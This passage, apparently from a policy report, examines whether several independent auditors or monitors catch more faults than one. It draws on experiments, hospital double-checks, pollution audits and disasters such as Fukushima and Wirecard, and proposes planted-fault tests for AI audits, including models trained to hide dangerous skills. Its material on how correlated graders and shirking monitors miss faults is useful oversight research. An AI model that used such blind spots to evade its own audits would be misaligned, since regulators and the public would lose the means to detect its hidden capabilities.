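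Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Harder questions did not seem to explain much of the trend. They warn that as models improve, people will probably rely more on AI graders while the graders increasingly miss the same things.

The warning is reasonable, but better graders also make fewer mistakes. If two independent graders each miss 20 per cent of dangerous answers, both will miss the same 4 per cent. If two better graders each miss 5 per cent and share half of those misses, both will miss only about 2.5 per cent. An auditor should therefore not choose a poor grader just because it is unusual. Because of the convergence, though, a second grader adds less than an auditor would expect from its separate score, so the money may be better spent on having people mark a sample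 of the answers. Kim and colleagues also advise testing each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers.

Both studies mainly used questions with a fixed set of answers, and their models were far weaker than those of late 2026. Their exact figures are therefore not reliable estimates for a current audit, where a grader might have to judge a long record of an AI agent's actions.

### Planting faults

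Experimenters could measure how much a given pair of auditors' misses overlap by planting known faults and recording which ones each auditor misses. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. But auditors miss faults far more often than an airliner's software fails, so their joint misses are frequent enough to count.

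Littlewood and colleagues had data of this kind from railway signalling. Researchers trained one group of computer science students to find faults by reading code and another to find them by running tests. Each student then examined two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. The researchers took these faults from real ones they had seen at signalling contractors. The results came from 27 code readers and 36 testers.

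Both groups missed between 40 and 50 per cent of the faults, but not the same ones. In the second program, 94 per cent of testers missed a fault that only 15 per cent of code readers missed. Code readers missed 70 per cent of the faults in the labels that describe a train's route over sections of track, while testers missed 29 per cent. Of all other faults, code readers missed 33 per cent and testers missed 55 per cent.

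From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults different pairs would miss.

| | Two code readers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second program | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although testers working alone did somewhat worse than code readers. It did slightly worse than independence would predict on the first program but better on the second, so negative covariance can occur in practice. The exact numbers mean little for other fields because the experiment had only sixteen faults and used student volunteers, and the pairs were hypothetical. The experiment is still much closer to auditing than the one on the 27 programs, because the students were looking for faults in somebody else's work.

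The planted-fault exercise suggested for detecting shirking could also show how much AI auditors overlap. A regulator might plant an unexplained download in an access log, a safeguard that fails in one language, and a model trained to conceal a dangerous skill, then have every auditor examine the same material separately. If two auditors missed the same faults, the regulator could replace one of them with someone who uses a different method. If every auditor missed a fault, it would be one that no current method finds.

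The test would have to be fairly large. With 100 planted faults, two auditors who each miss 20 per cent would both miss about 4 of the same faults if they were independent, and about 6 if they resembled the two similar auditors in the earlier example. Chance could easily produce that difference. Distinguishing independent auditors from similar ones with reasonable confidence would take around 500 faults, which is feasible when each fault is a log entry but not when each is a specially trained model. When faults are that hard to produce, it would be better to have many auditors examine a few, as in the railway experiment, and see which faults are hard for which kind of auditor.

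Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. If they are too easy, every auditor will find them and the grid will be empty. A regulator can plant only faults its staff can imagine, and nobody designing a test for the 747 before 1982 would have thought of volcanic ash. Taking faults from real incidents, as the railway researchers did, reduces this problem, but a planted-fault test will still tend to underestimate how often auditors miss the same new kind of fault.

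## Do people check less carefully when someone else checks too?

Planting faults can show how often two auditors miss the same ones, but each auditor may also miss more because someone else is checking. Sagan assumed such shirking in his model of nuclear guards, and Bunn disputed how quickly it grows, but neither had measurements. Psychologists, hospital researchers and economists have measured it, mostly in tasks much simpler than a safety audit.

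### Bystanders and paired monitors

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played them a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the recording cut the victim off. The figure fell to 62 per cent with one other listener and to 31 per cent with four others. The formula that Sagan used for guards gives the chance that at least one person helps as 85 per cent with one listener, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five. The extra listeners therefore made almost no difference to whether the victim got help, and help would have come later, since about half of the lone listeners had responded after 45 seconds but nobody in the largest groups had.

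Bystanders are only a loose model for auditors. Nobody had hired the students to respond, and they worried about making fools of themselves. They had also noticed the emergency, and many who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. An auditor has a contract, a fee and a report to sign, and usually finds it harder to find a fault than to decide whether to mention it. The experiment is more relevant to an auditor who has seen something worrying and assumes that another firm will raise it.

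Monitoring a machine is closer to an auditor's work. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Cymek told some pairs that only their joint result would count and others that they would each get individual feedback. When only the joint result counted, each partner made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each did about as well as a person working alone, and the pair did better.

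The 25 per cent loss is slightly larger than the one Sagan assumed, where adding a second guard makes each guard 20 per cent less effective. But reduced effort alone probably doesn't explain why the pairs lost their whole advantage. If the partners' misses had been independent, the pairs would still have found more failures than any lone monitor who found less than 89 per cent of them. Either the lone monitors were very good, the partners tended to skip the same checks, or the experiment was too small to detect the remaining benefit.

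### Checking after someone else

Auditors often work one after another, and the second may or may not read the first one's report. Cymek tested both arrangements in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 images resembling mammograms for 36 hidden copies of the letter E.

In the first experiment, nobody saw a partner's marks. People who believed they were half of a pair searched for as long as people working alone, and found at least as many targets. A lone searcher found about 40 per cent of the targets, and two people's combined results covered 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent the product rule predicts. Cymek had told the pairs that only their joint result would count, so people do not always need individual scores to keep working.

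In the second experiment, the second searchers saw marks that supposedly came from their partners. Cymek had scripted the marks to be perfect for three quarters of the session and then stop. The second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while people who went first and knew that a partner would see their work spent 8.9. Once the marks stopped, the second searchers found an average of 3.1 of the nine remaining targets, almost the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone. Pairs still found 67 per cent of these targets.

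An earlier study from the same laboratory found a much larger drop in effort among second checkers who could see a reliable partner's results. Those participants were doing other tasks at the same time, so a heavy workload may make people more willing to rely on a colleague. If so, auditors who are short of time would be more likely to shirk than the volunteers who only had to search images.

A first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks covered every fault in the first three quarters of the session, but left out five after that. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, missing about 15 per cent, while students working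 after the robot found 3.3, missing about 34 per cent.

Yet both groups spent about the same time on each board and searched almost the whole surface. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the faults without taking them in. A regulator who counted an auditor's hours or the files they opened would not detect this kind of shirking.

The experiment had few participants and only five faults that mattered, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The second check was still useful. If the students kept the robot's correct marks, they and the robot together missed fewer than 2 of 96 faults, whereas students working alone missed about a fifth. A good first checker can therefore reduce the number of missed faults even if it makes the second checker less attentive.

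People may be right to save effort when, in their experience, little remains to be found. In a document-checking study that Cymek describes, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Saving effort becomes dangerous if the first checker gets worse without warning, as the robot did, or meets a kind of fault it has never seen. An audit firm with an excellent record could likewise lead the next firm to check less carefully.

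### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and their experience shows what happens when these checks are compulsory. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how a dose had been checked compared it with the patient's records.

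Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the required checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be. The rest were incomplete or were not done.

For these doses, there was no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. For the other 1,577 doses, the second check was optional, and nurses did one about a quarter of the time. When they did, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower, and the errors that occurred were potentially less serious.

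This does not prove that optional checks work better than compulsory ones. The error rate may have been lower because nurses asked for a second check when they had more time, or because careful nurses asked more often. The two estimates also overlap, and 36 examples are too few to show much about independent checks. The result is more a warning about policy than a measurement of what a second person can catch, because almost none of the required checks had the independence that was supposed to make them useful.

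Two people can discuss a mistake without noticing it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the nurses' double-checks could have caught 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the wrong step together without recognising the error. Staff may also skip most of the double-check. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of only one of its seven items.

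Better studies might still show a benefit. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, three of them randomised. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, most studies that compared double with single checks did not establish whether staff had checked independently. They may have measured the value of a second signature. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* also distinguishes a documented check from an independent one. A regulator that receives two audit reports likewise needs to establish whether the auditors worked independently.

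### Two firms, one opinion

Professional auditors have more to lose than students in a laboratory, since after a bad audit they may lose clients or their licence, or have to pay damages. The closest test of whether they shirk when someone else is also checking is the joint audit, in which two firms audit one company's accounts and sign a single opinion.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, used a theoretical model to show that a joint audit by one big firm and one small firm can produce less precise evidence than an audit by one firm, because the two free-ride on each other. They could do so because they share the damages from a wrong opinion, so each gains less from extra testing.

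France has required joint audits since 1966. Denmark abolished a similar requirement in 2005. In 2010 the European Commission proposed pairing one of the four largest firms with a smaller one, mainly to reduce the largest firms' dominance of the market. Deng and colleagues worried about this pairing. The European Union's 2014 reform left joint audits voluntary.

Companies' accounts show no obvious benefit from the French requirement. Researchers often judge audit quality by discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement about when to record income and costs. Large accruals can mean that managers are manipulating profits. Large French companies have about the same level of these accruals as other large European companies. They may do worse on another measure, because their profits land just above a target more often, which suggests that auditors let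 managers adjust the figures. Research on Denmark after the change has mostly found lower fees with one auditor and no clear difference in quality.

These comparisons are weak evidence of shirking. France differs from its neighbours in many ways besides the number of auditors, and profits are an indirect measure of what auditors missed. Two firms that sign one opinion can also divide the accounts between them, so that only one firm examines each part. The second firm would then add little even if both worked hard. The findings are evidence against simply assuming that two signatures are better than one, but we can infer little from them about two firms that examine the same accounts separately and publish separate opinions.

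### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that another check can make auditors more careful comes from a field trial in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on the trial, which involved the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the plant's water and air. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but actually taking the measurements at a textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

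The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not look for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that these backchecks would happen, but not where.
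- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent backcheckers to plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. Those auditors had reported only 7 per cent of plants as above the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the backcheckers found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, while few of the backcheckers' readings did.

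Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting firms that were more honest.

Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Part of this difference came from a few very high readings under the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so a plant slightly above the limit had less reason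 to cut its pollution.

The trial cannot show how much of this was due to the backchecks, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. To isolate the backchecks' effect, the researchers would have needed some plants that faced backchecks but still chose and paid their own auditors. They had too small a sample to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to depend on others. For example, backchecks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again.

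When accuracy pay began in the second year, auditors' reported readings under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old one. This suggests that pay mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Fear of exclusion probably mattered too. Taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500, so the bonus alone would not have persuaded the average auditor to do the work. Auditors also reported more truthfully in the first year, when they could not earn a bonus but could still expect to lose future work if they lied.

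The trial is consistent with the experiments on shirking, because a backchecker who catches an auditor's mistake reveals who made it, while a partner who catches it protects the auditor from its consequences. The trial was also mainly about lying, and it is easier for a dishonest auditor to stop inventing readings than for an honest one to start noticing subtle faults.

### When a second check keeps its value

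The second checker should not see the first one's result before finishing. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs that checked independently were more accurate than pairs that checked together. Checking independently protects against both copying and shirking, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the difference.

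Keeping the checkers apart can increase false alarms. In a study of real mammograms that Cymek cites, slightly more cancers were detected when second readers could not see the first diagnosis, but there were also slightly more false alarms. In her own second experiment, people who could see a partner's marks raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone. A regulator could get most of both benefits, more detections and fewer false alarms, by requiring two auditors to submit their findings separately before they discuss the differences.

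Each checker also needs a separate score, at least when the work is long or tedious. The blinded searchers in Cymek's experiment kept up their effort without one, but their session lasted only about an hour. An audit can take months, and a firm may repeat it for years. A joint opinion makes separate scores almost impossible, because nobody outside the two firms can tell which firm failed to do what. If each firm signed its own report on the same evidence, outsiders could score them separately.

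Scoring checkers separately has little effect unless somebody discovers what they miss. Airports continuously test for misses by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which helps because people are worse at spotting things they almost never see. Planted-fault tests could do the same for auditors if regulators ran them during ordinary audits instead of once at the start.

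Backchecks do not require anyone to invent a fault, but the evidence has to last until someone can examine it again. The Gujarat backcheckers could return to the same chimney ten days later. An AI developer may have replaced a model or changed its safeguards by then, and if a second team's results differed, it could not tell whether the first auditor had been careless or the system had changed. The developer would therefore have to keep the exact version the auditor tested, along with the relevant logs and settings.

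### An experiment for AI audits

None of these studies measured how AI auditors behave. A regulator could do so by extending the planted-fault exercise suggested earlier, which compares audit teams that believe they are the only check with teams that expect another firm to check after them. A third group would receive a report from another firm that had missed some of the faults. In each group, half the teams would earn a bonus for their own accuracy and half for the combined accuracy of two teams.

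The regulator should compare how many faults the teams miss, not how long they work, because the students who followed the robot worked as long as the others. To reliably detect a rise in the miss rate from 20 to 30 per cent, it would need each of the six conditions to include about 300 attempts to find a fault. With ten faults per team, that means at least 30 teams per condition, or 180 in all, which is probably more than the AI audit industry could supply. The regulator could start with two conditions and test every team in both, with different faults each time. It could also recruit individual auditors for shorter tasks, although it would learn less about how firms divide work and blame.

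Auditors in an experiment may be unusually careful, as guards may be in a mock attack. A regulator could therefore vary the conditions of real audits, as the Gujarat trial did. It could tell randomly chosen firms that a second audit will follow, then backcheck a sample from every group. Firms would have to agree to this in advance, but they need not know their group until the audit begins.

The same experiment should include an AI system as the first checker, since auditors may soon receive a machine's findings before they start. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through. A short trial could easily miss this behaviour, because the students in the robot experiment had three quarters of a session to learn that the machine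 was reliable. The regulator would need to let auditors work with an accurate system for weeks before introducing faults that the system misses.

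## Who answers for a failure that several bodies could have caught?

Even careful auditors can miss a fault if each believes that looking for it is somebody else's job. Critics of overlapping oversight say this happens often, and that the bodies then blame one another. Inquiries into several disasters seem to support them. But people in this debate use "responsibility" in three senses, and adding an overseer affects each sense differently.

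### Task, explanation and penalty

A body can be responsible for an audit because it must carry it out, explain afterwards what it did, or bear the penalty if a fault gets through.

Suppose a regulator hires two firms to audit the safety valves at a chemical plant. The regulator can safely require an explanation from both, since one firm's account doesn't diminish the other's and the regulator can compare them. Sharing a penalty is riskier, because splitting one fine between the firms would encourage them to shirk, as in Cheng's model of teams.

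Leaving a task unassigned does more damage. Suppose both contracts require only that the firm "review" the valves. Each firm reads the maintenance records and assumes that the other will open the valves and test them. Both can later justify their work, but neither would have found a stuck valve. The regulator could have prevented this by adding one sentence to either contract that assigned the test. It could also have assigned the test to both firms, as long as each knew that it had to do the test whatever the other did.

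*The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* calls the wider difficulty the "problem of many hands". Many people contribute a little to a bad outcome, nobody's contribution is large enough to justify the whole blame, and each passes the blame to others. Giving the whole task to one body makes it easier to decide whom to blame, but it doesn't necessarily make a failure less likely.

### One organisation, several overseers

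Political scientists have also studied organisations that must explain themselves to several overseers, an arrangement they call multiple accountability. Many expect it to go badly. An agency may freeze because no decision satisfies everybody, a problem Jonathan Koppell named "multiple accountabilities disorder". It may also escape control altogether. Robert Keohane suggested that a clever official would keep adding people to answer to until accountability disappeared, rather than openly refuse to answer to the public.

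*The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* tests seven such fears at five large Dutch agencies, including the land registry and the forest authority. Each agency answered to both a ministry and a board of commissioners. The researchers read minutes and reports and interviewed managers, board members and civil servants.

| Feared harm | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Conflicting demands | More demands, but few serious dilemmas |
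| Cost | Modest fees, but a drain on senior managers' time |
| Constant fault-finding | No sign of it |
| Blame games | Some, on both sides |
| Paralysis | None |
| Escape from control | Slight signs, since boards often sided with the agency |
| Empty ritual | A risk, since ministries could overrule the boards |

After one policy crisis, a ministry told parliament that an agency's board should have done its work better. A ministry official later admitted to researchers that this was untrue and that the ministry had known it.

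The two overseers, the minister and the board, sometimes asked usefully different questions. Parliament had ordered the forest authority to leave a nature reserve alone, so in cold winters many of the cattle and wild horses there died. The minister wanted to know why the animals were dying. The board accepted the policy and pressed the authority to explain it better to the public. The authority could answer both without contradicting itself.

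This is only modest evidence for a second overseer. The managers and officials insisted that the boards had influence but struggled to give examples, and an overseer that asks for little will rarely overload anyone. The ministries also won every conflict the researchers found between a ministry and a board, so there was little doubt about who had final authority, whereas two regulators of equal rank might work together less well.

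In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) studied the number of overseers separately from the conflict between them. They asked 270 Dutch regulators how they would respond to realistic scenarios. Having more overseers and facing conflicting demands both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help or procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect. Overseers may therefore relieve an organisation more by agreeing on common criteria than by having one of them withdraw.

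### Two nuclear safety bodies in Japan

Japan strengthened its double-checking of nuclear plants after an accident in 1999, when two workers received fatal doses of radiation at a fuel factory in Tokaimura. The agency that licensed the factory had not adequately assessed its hazards. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, the government then enlarged an advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, from 20 staff to 92 and gave it a regular role in double-checking regulation.

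By 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated power plants from inside the ministry responsible for the country's energy supply, including nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, reviewed NISA's work and could demand reports from it, but only the ministry could license plants.

The second check used much the same standards as the first. NISA judged reactor designs against guides the Commission had written, and the Commission then reviewed NISA's judgement against those same guides. Under one guide, designers did not need to plan for a long loss of electrical power, on the assumption that crews would restore it. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power for days, and three reactors melted down.

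Other public bodies had disagreed about the tsunami risk. According to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a government earthquake research body warned in 2002 that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along a stretch of coast that included Fukushima. The Cabinet Office had the research body add a caution about the limits of the data. In 2006 a report for the government's disaster council left such earthquakes out of its planning, after the council's staff argued that areas with no record of large earthquakes could wait for further research. TEPCO, the plant's operator, estimated that a tsunami larger than the plant was designed for had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, and concluded that the risk was not high. Seismologists also disagreed about the 2002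 warning, so even a strong regulator would have faced uncertainty.

The commission of inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, blamed both the regulators and TEPCO. Scientific American reported its finding that the regulators knew the plants needed strengthening to meet new guidelines but said that the operator should act "autonomously". The commission also found that TEPCO strongly influenced the regulators and then escaped responsibility by "passing accountability to the government agencies", as quoted by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026).

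Experts had noticed the blurred roles before the accident. Nishiwaki's *Problems and Study of Regulations on Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) discussed problems with the double-check system. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), visiting experts gave high priority to clarifying the roles of NISA and the Commission, especially in writing safety guides. After the accident, the IAEA again called for independence and clear roles, according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011).

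However, clear roles alone would probably not have been enough. NISA took on a definite task in 2006, when it required operators to recheck their plants' earthquake resistance by 2009. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* recounts the Diet commission's findings that TEPCO produced only incomplete interim reports and NISA let the deadline slip. Kurokawa, who chaired the commission, describes its conclusion as regulatory capture, which a clear remit does not by itself end.

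In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with a single regulator outside the energy ministry. That changed both the number of regulators and their independence, so the new regulator's record can't show which change mattered more.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer and later a judge, led the official review of the accident. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he explained that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe.

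The aircraft already had a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew it up with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. On paper, the project team could refuse the work as the customer, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, would check it as independent adviser.

The document was obviously incomplete. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's criticisms. These included the danger of fire around the hot pipe. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly and they could sign it off.

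The project team and QinetiQ could each have discovered otherwise by reading BAE's reports. But the project team delegated the job to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ never clarified its role and did not read the reports, yet still supported the sign-off. Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. In extracts from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and says that it missed the key dangers. He holds BAE substantially responsible and gives QinetiQ a share of the blame.

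QinetiQ's failure is the clearest example here of an unassigned task. It was responsible for giving advice, but nobody had specified whether that meant reading every hazard entry or attending meetings and asking questions. Its signature then made the ministry's own check seem less necessary. A better contract could have fixed this without removing the second check. It would have had to name the document that QinetiQ must read, because audits of safety cases tend to examine how people produced the case rather than what it contains, according to the review quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

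Haddon-Cave also blamed financial pressure and cuts, which weakened both the project team and its supervisors. In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. These included a new independent airworthiness authority, which added a check, and a system of "duty holders", which assigned responsibility more clearly by making senior people personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft under their command.

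### Three checks on Wirecard

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), could examine those accounts a second time. The state regulator, BaFin, was the next level of oversight and could compel a company to cooperate.

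The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) examined how FREP and BaFin had supervised Wirecard. FREP could question Wirecard's managers and contact its auditor only with the company's consent. FREP said it reached its limits when top managers were themselves committing fraud, because they could give it false documents. BaFin could take over an examination if it had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work.

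FREP and BaFin disagreed about their roles when fraud was suspected, despite discussing them at a meeting in October 2015. FREP understood that the German procedure was not designed to investigate suspected crimes. BaFin understood that neither body had to investigate such crimes fully, but that FREP still had to examine the accounts when there were signs of fraud. FREP also believed that BaFin could have taken over the case if it suspected fraud, but BaFin believed that the law did not allow it to do so on that ground.

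It was also hard for BaFin to form substantial doubts, because confidentiality rules limited what it could learn about FREP's examination. BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard in February 2019 but did not ask for a progress report until after 27 April 2020. FREP had doubted that it had to report before finishing. The German parliament's research service settled the question in BaFin's favour on 2 July 2020, after Wirecard had filed for insolvency.

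The silence also led FREP to misread BaFin's actions. In February 2019 BaFin temporarily banned investors from increasing their bets against Wirecard's shares, and it was investigating possible market manipulation. These actions gave FREP no information about Wirecard's accounts, but FREP took them as a possible sign that BaFin had found no wrongdoing at the company. BaFin later called that a misunderstanding.

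By late 2019 both supervisors were waiting for KPMG, the accounting firm Wirecard had hired to investigate the allegations, reportedly with a budget of €10 million and up to 40 staff. FREP's budget for special examinations in 2018 was €400,000, so waiting was understandable. In its April 2020 report, KPMG raised serious questions but did not conclude that there was fraud. EY then investigated further, and on 16 June it told BaFin that someone had falsified the confirmations of the missing money.

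ESMA concluded that FREP and BaFin had different understandings of each other's role. It recommended wider powers and fewer restrictions on sharing information, and assumed that the two-tier system would continue. It did not examine EY's audit, so it could not determine how much the audit contributed to the failure. It also wrote that a complex international fraud by top managers is very hard to uncover, "certainly by a single organisation", and credited persistent individuals, including journalists, with bringing it to light.

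Of the three disasters, Wirecard's best supports the critics, because the confusion affected particular decisions. If both bodies had known that BaFin would take over at the first credible sign of fraud, BaFin might have questioned banks and auditors in 2019. Even then, ESMA thought wider powers would only have improved the chance of an earlier referral to prosecutors. German lawmakers have since made several changes at once, as Japan's did, abolishing FREP's role and giving BaFin the whole task along with stronger powers.

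### Volkswagen and the road test

Outsiders with no official role exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the tests, expecting them to show Europeans that diesel cars could be clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory because Volkswagen's software detected the official test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it.

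The research group had no duty to check the cars, owed no regulator an explanation and would have faced no penalty for missing the fraud. It succeeded because it used a different method, which avoided a blind spot that the official laboratories shared. Giving one laboratory sole and clear responsibility for emissions would not have exposed the fraud if that laboratory had kept the official test.

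But the discovery alone did not stop the fraud. The engineers published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical excuses. California's air regulator kept testing the cars, and it joined the federal regulator in threatening to withhold approval for the next year's models. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

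Europe had similar evidence earlier. In 2011, the European Commission's research centre published tests in which diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. National authorities approved the cars, while the Commission wrote the rules and oversaw how countries applied them, and neither looked for illegal software. A European Parliament inquiry later blamed both. The contrast with California suggests that anyone can help find a fault, but at least one body must have both the power and the duty to act on it.

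### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, leaving much of the technical work to authorised Boeing employees. Authorities in other countries largely accepted the certification but kept their own power to act. One faulty sensor could cause an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and a panel of international aviation authorities later found that the FAA had not understood the system well enough.

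A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it still had no basis to ground it. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of 13 March, and the FAA did so that afternoon, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

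Other overseers acted here while the main one hesitated, but the benefit is easy to exaggerate. The foreign authorities had not found the flaw during certification, and they too let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first crash. Their early decisions grounded many aircraft about two days sooner. They may also have put pressure on the FAA, although it might have acted on the new evidence anyway.

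The foreign authorities probably contributed more afterwards. The European regulator independently reviewed Boeing's changes before it let the MAX fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. This time the regulator itself examined critical parts of the design, and Boeing and the FAA knew in advance that it would.

### What accident inquiries leave out

Inquiries begin with a failure, so they rarely record the occasions when a second overseer prevented one. Suppose that 400 plants each have one serious fault, and that every missed fault causes an accident. Half the plants have one auditor, who misses 20 per cent of faults. The other half have two auditors with unclear roles, who sometimes leave work to each other and together miss 10 per cent. The plants with one auditor have 40 accidents and the plants with two have 20.

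An inquiry into any of those 20 accidents would find two bodies that could have caught the fault. It might find that each had expected the other to act, and it could reasonably recommend a single auditor. If every plant with two auditors followed that advice, accidents at those plants would double. The inquiries would be right about what happened at each plant but would still give bad advice, because none of them examined the 20 faults that only the second auditor had caught.

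All five cases in this section became famous because something went badly wrong, including the two in which outsiders did well. Nobody can therefore estimate from them how often a second body helps or how often blurred roles cause harm.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because once investigators know which document mattered, a failure to read it seems inexcusable, even if it was one of thousands. ESMA's reviewers said they tried to ignore what they had since learned about Wirecard and challenged one another when they suspected hindsight. An inquiry can also find fault only with the bodies its terms cover. Better Finance (2020), an investors' group, complained that ESMA had not looked into how BaFin handled detailed warnings in the financial press. ESMA did, however, criticise both supervisors for overlooking press reports when they chose which accounts to examine.

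Blurred roles may also be a symptom of weak auditors. An agency that is afraid of an industry, or too short of staff to challenge it, has good reason to say the decision belongs to somebody else. A clearer remit would remove that excuse without making the agency less afraid or better staffed. One way to tell whether blurred roles or weak auditors caused a failure is to imagine the same people, with the same powers, in a single body. At Fukushima, that body would still have been close to the industry. In the Nimrod case, it would still have had to read the reports. At Wirecard, a merger would at least have removed the dispute over who could take over the investigation.

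### A log of who caught what

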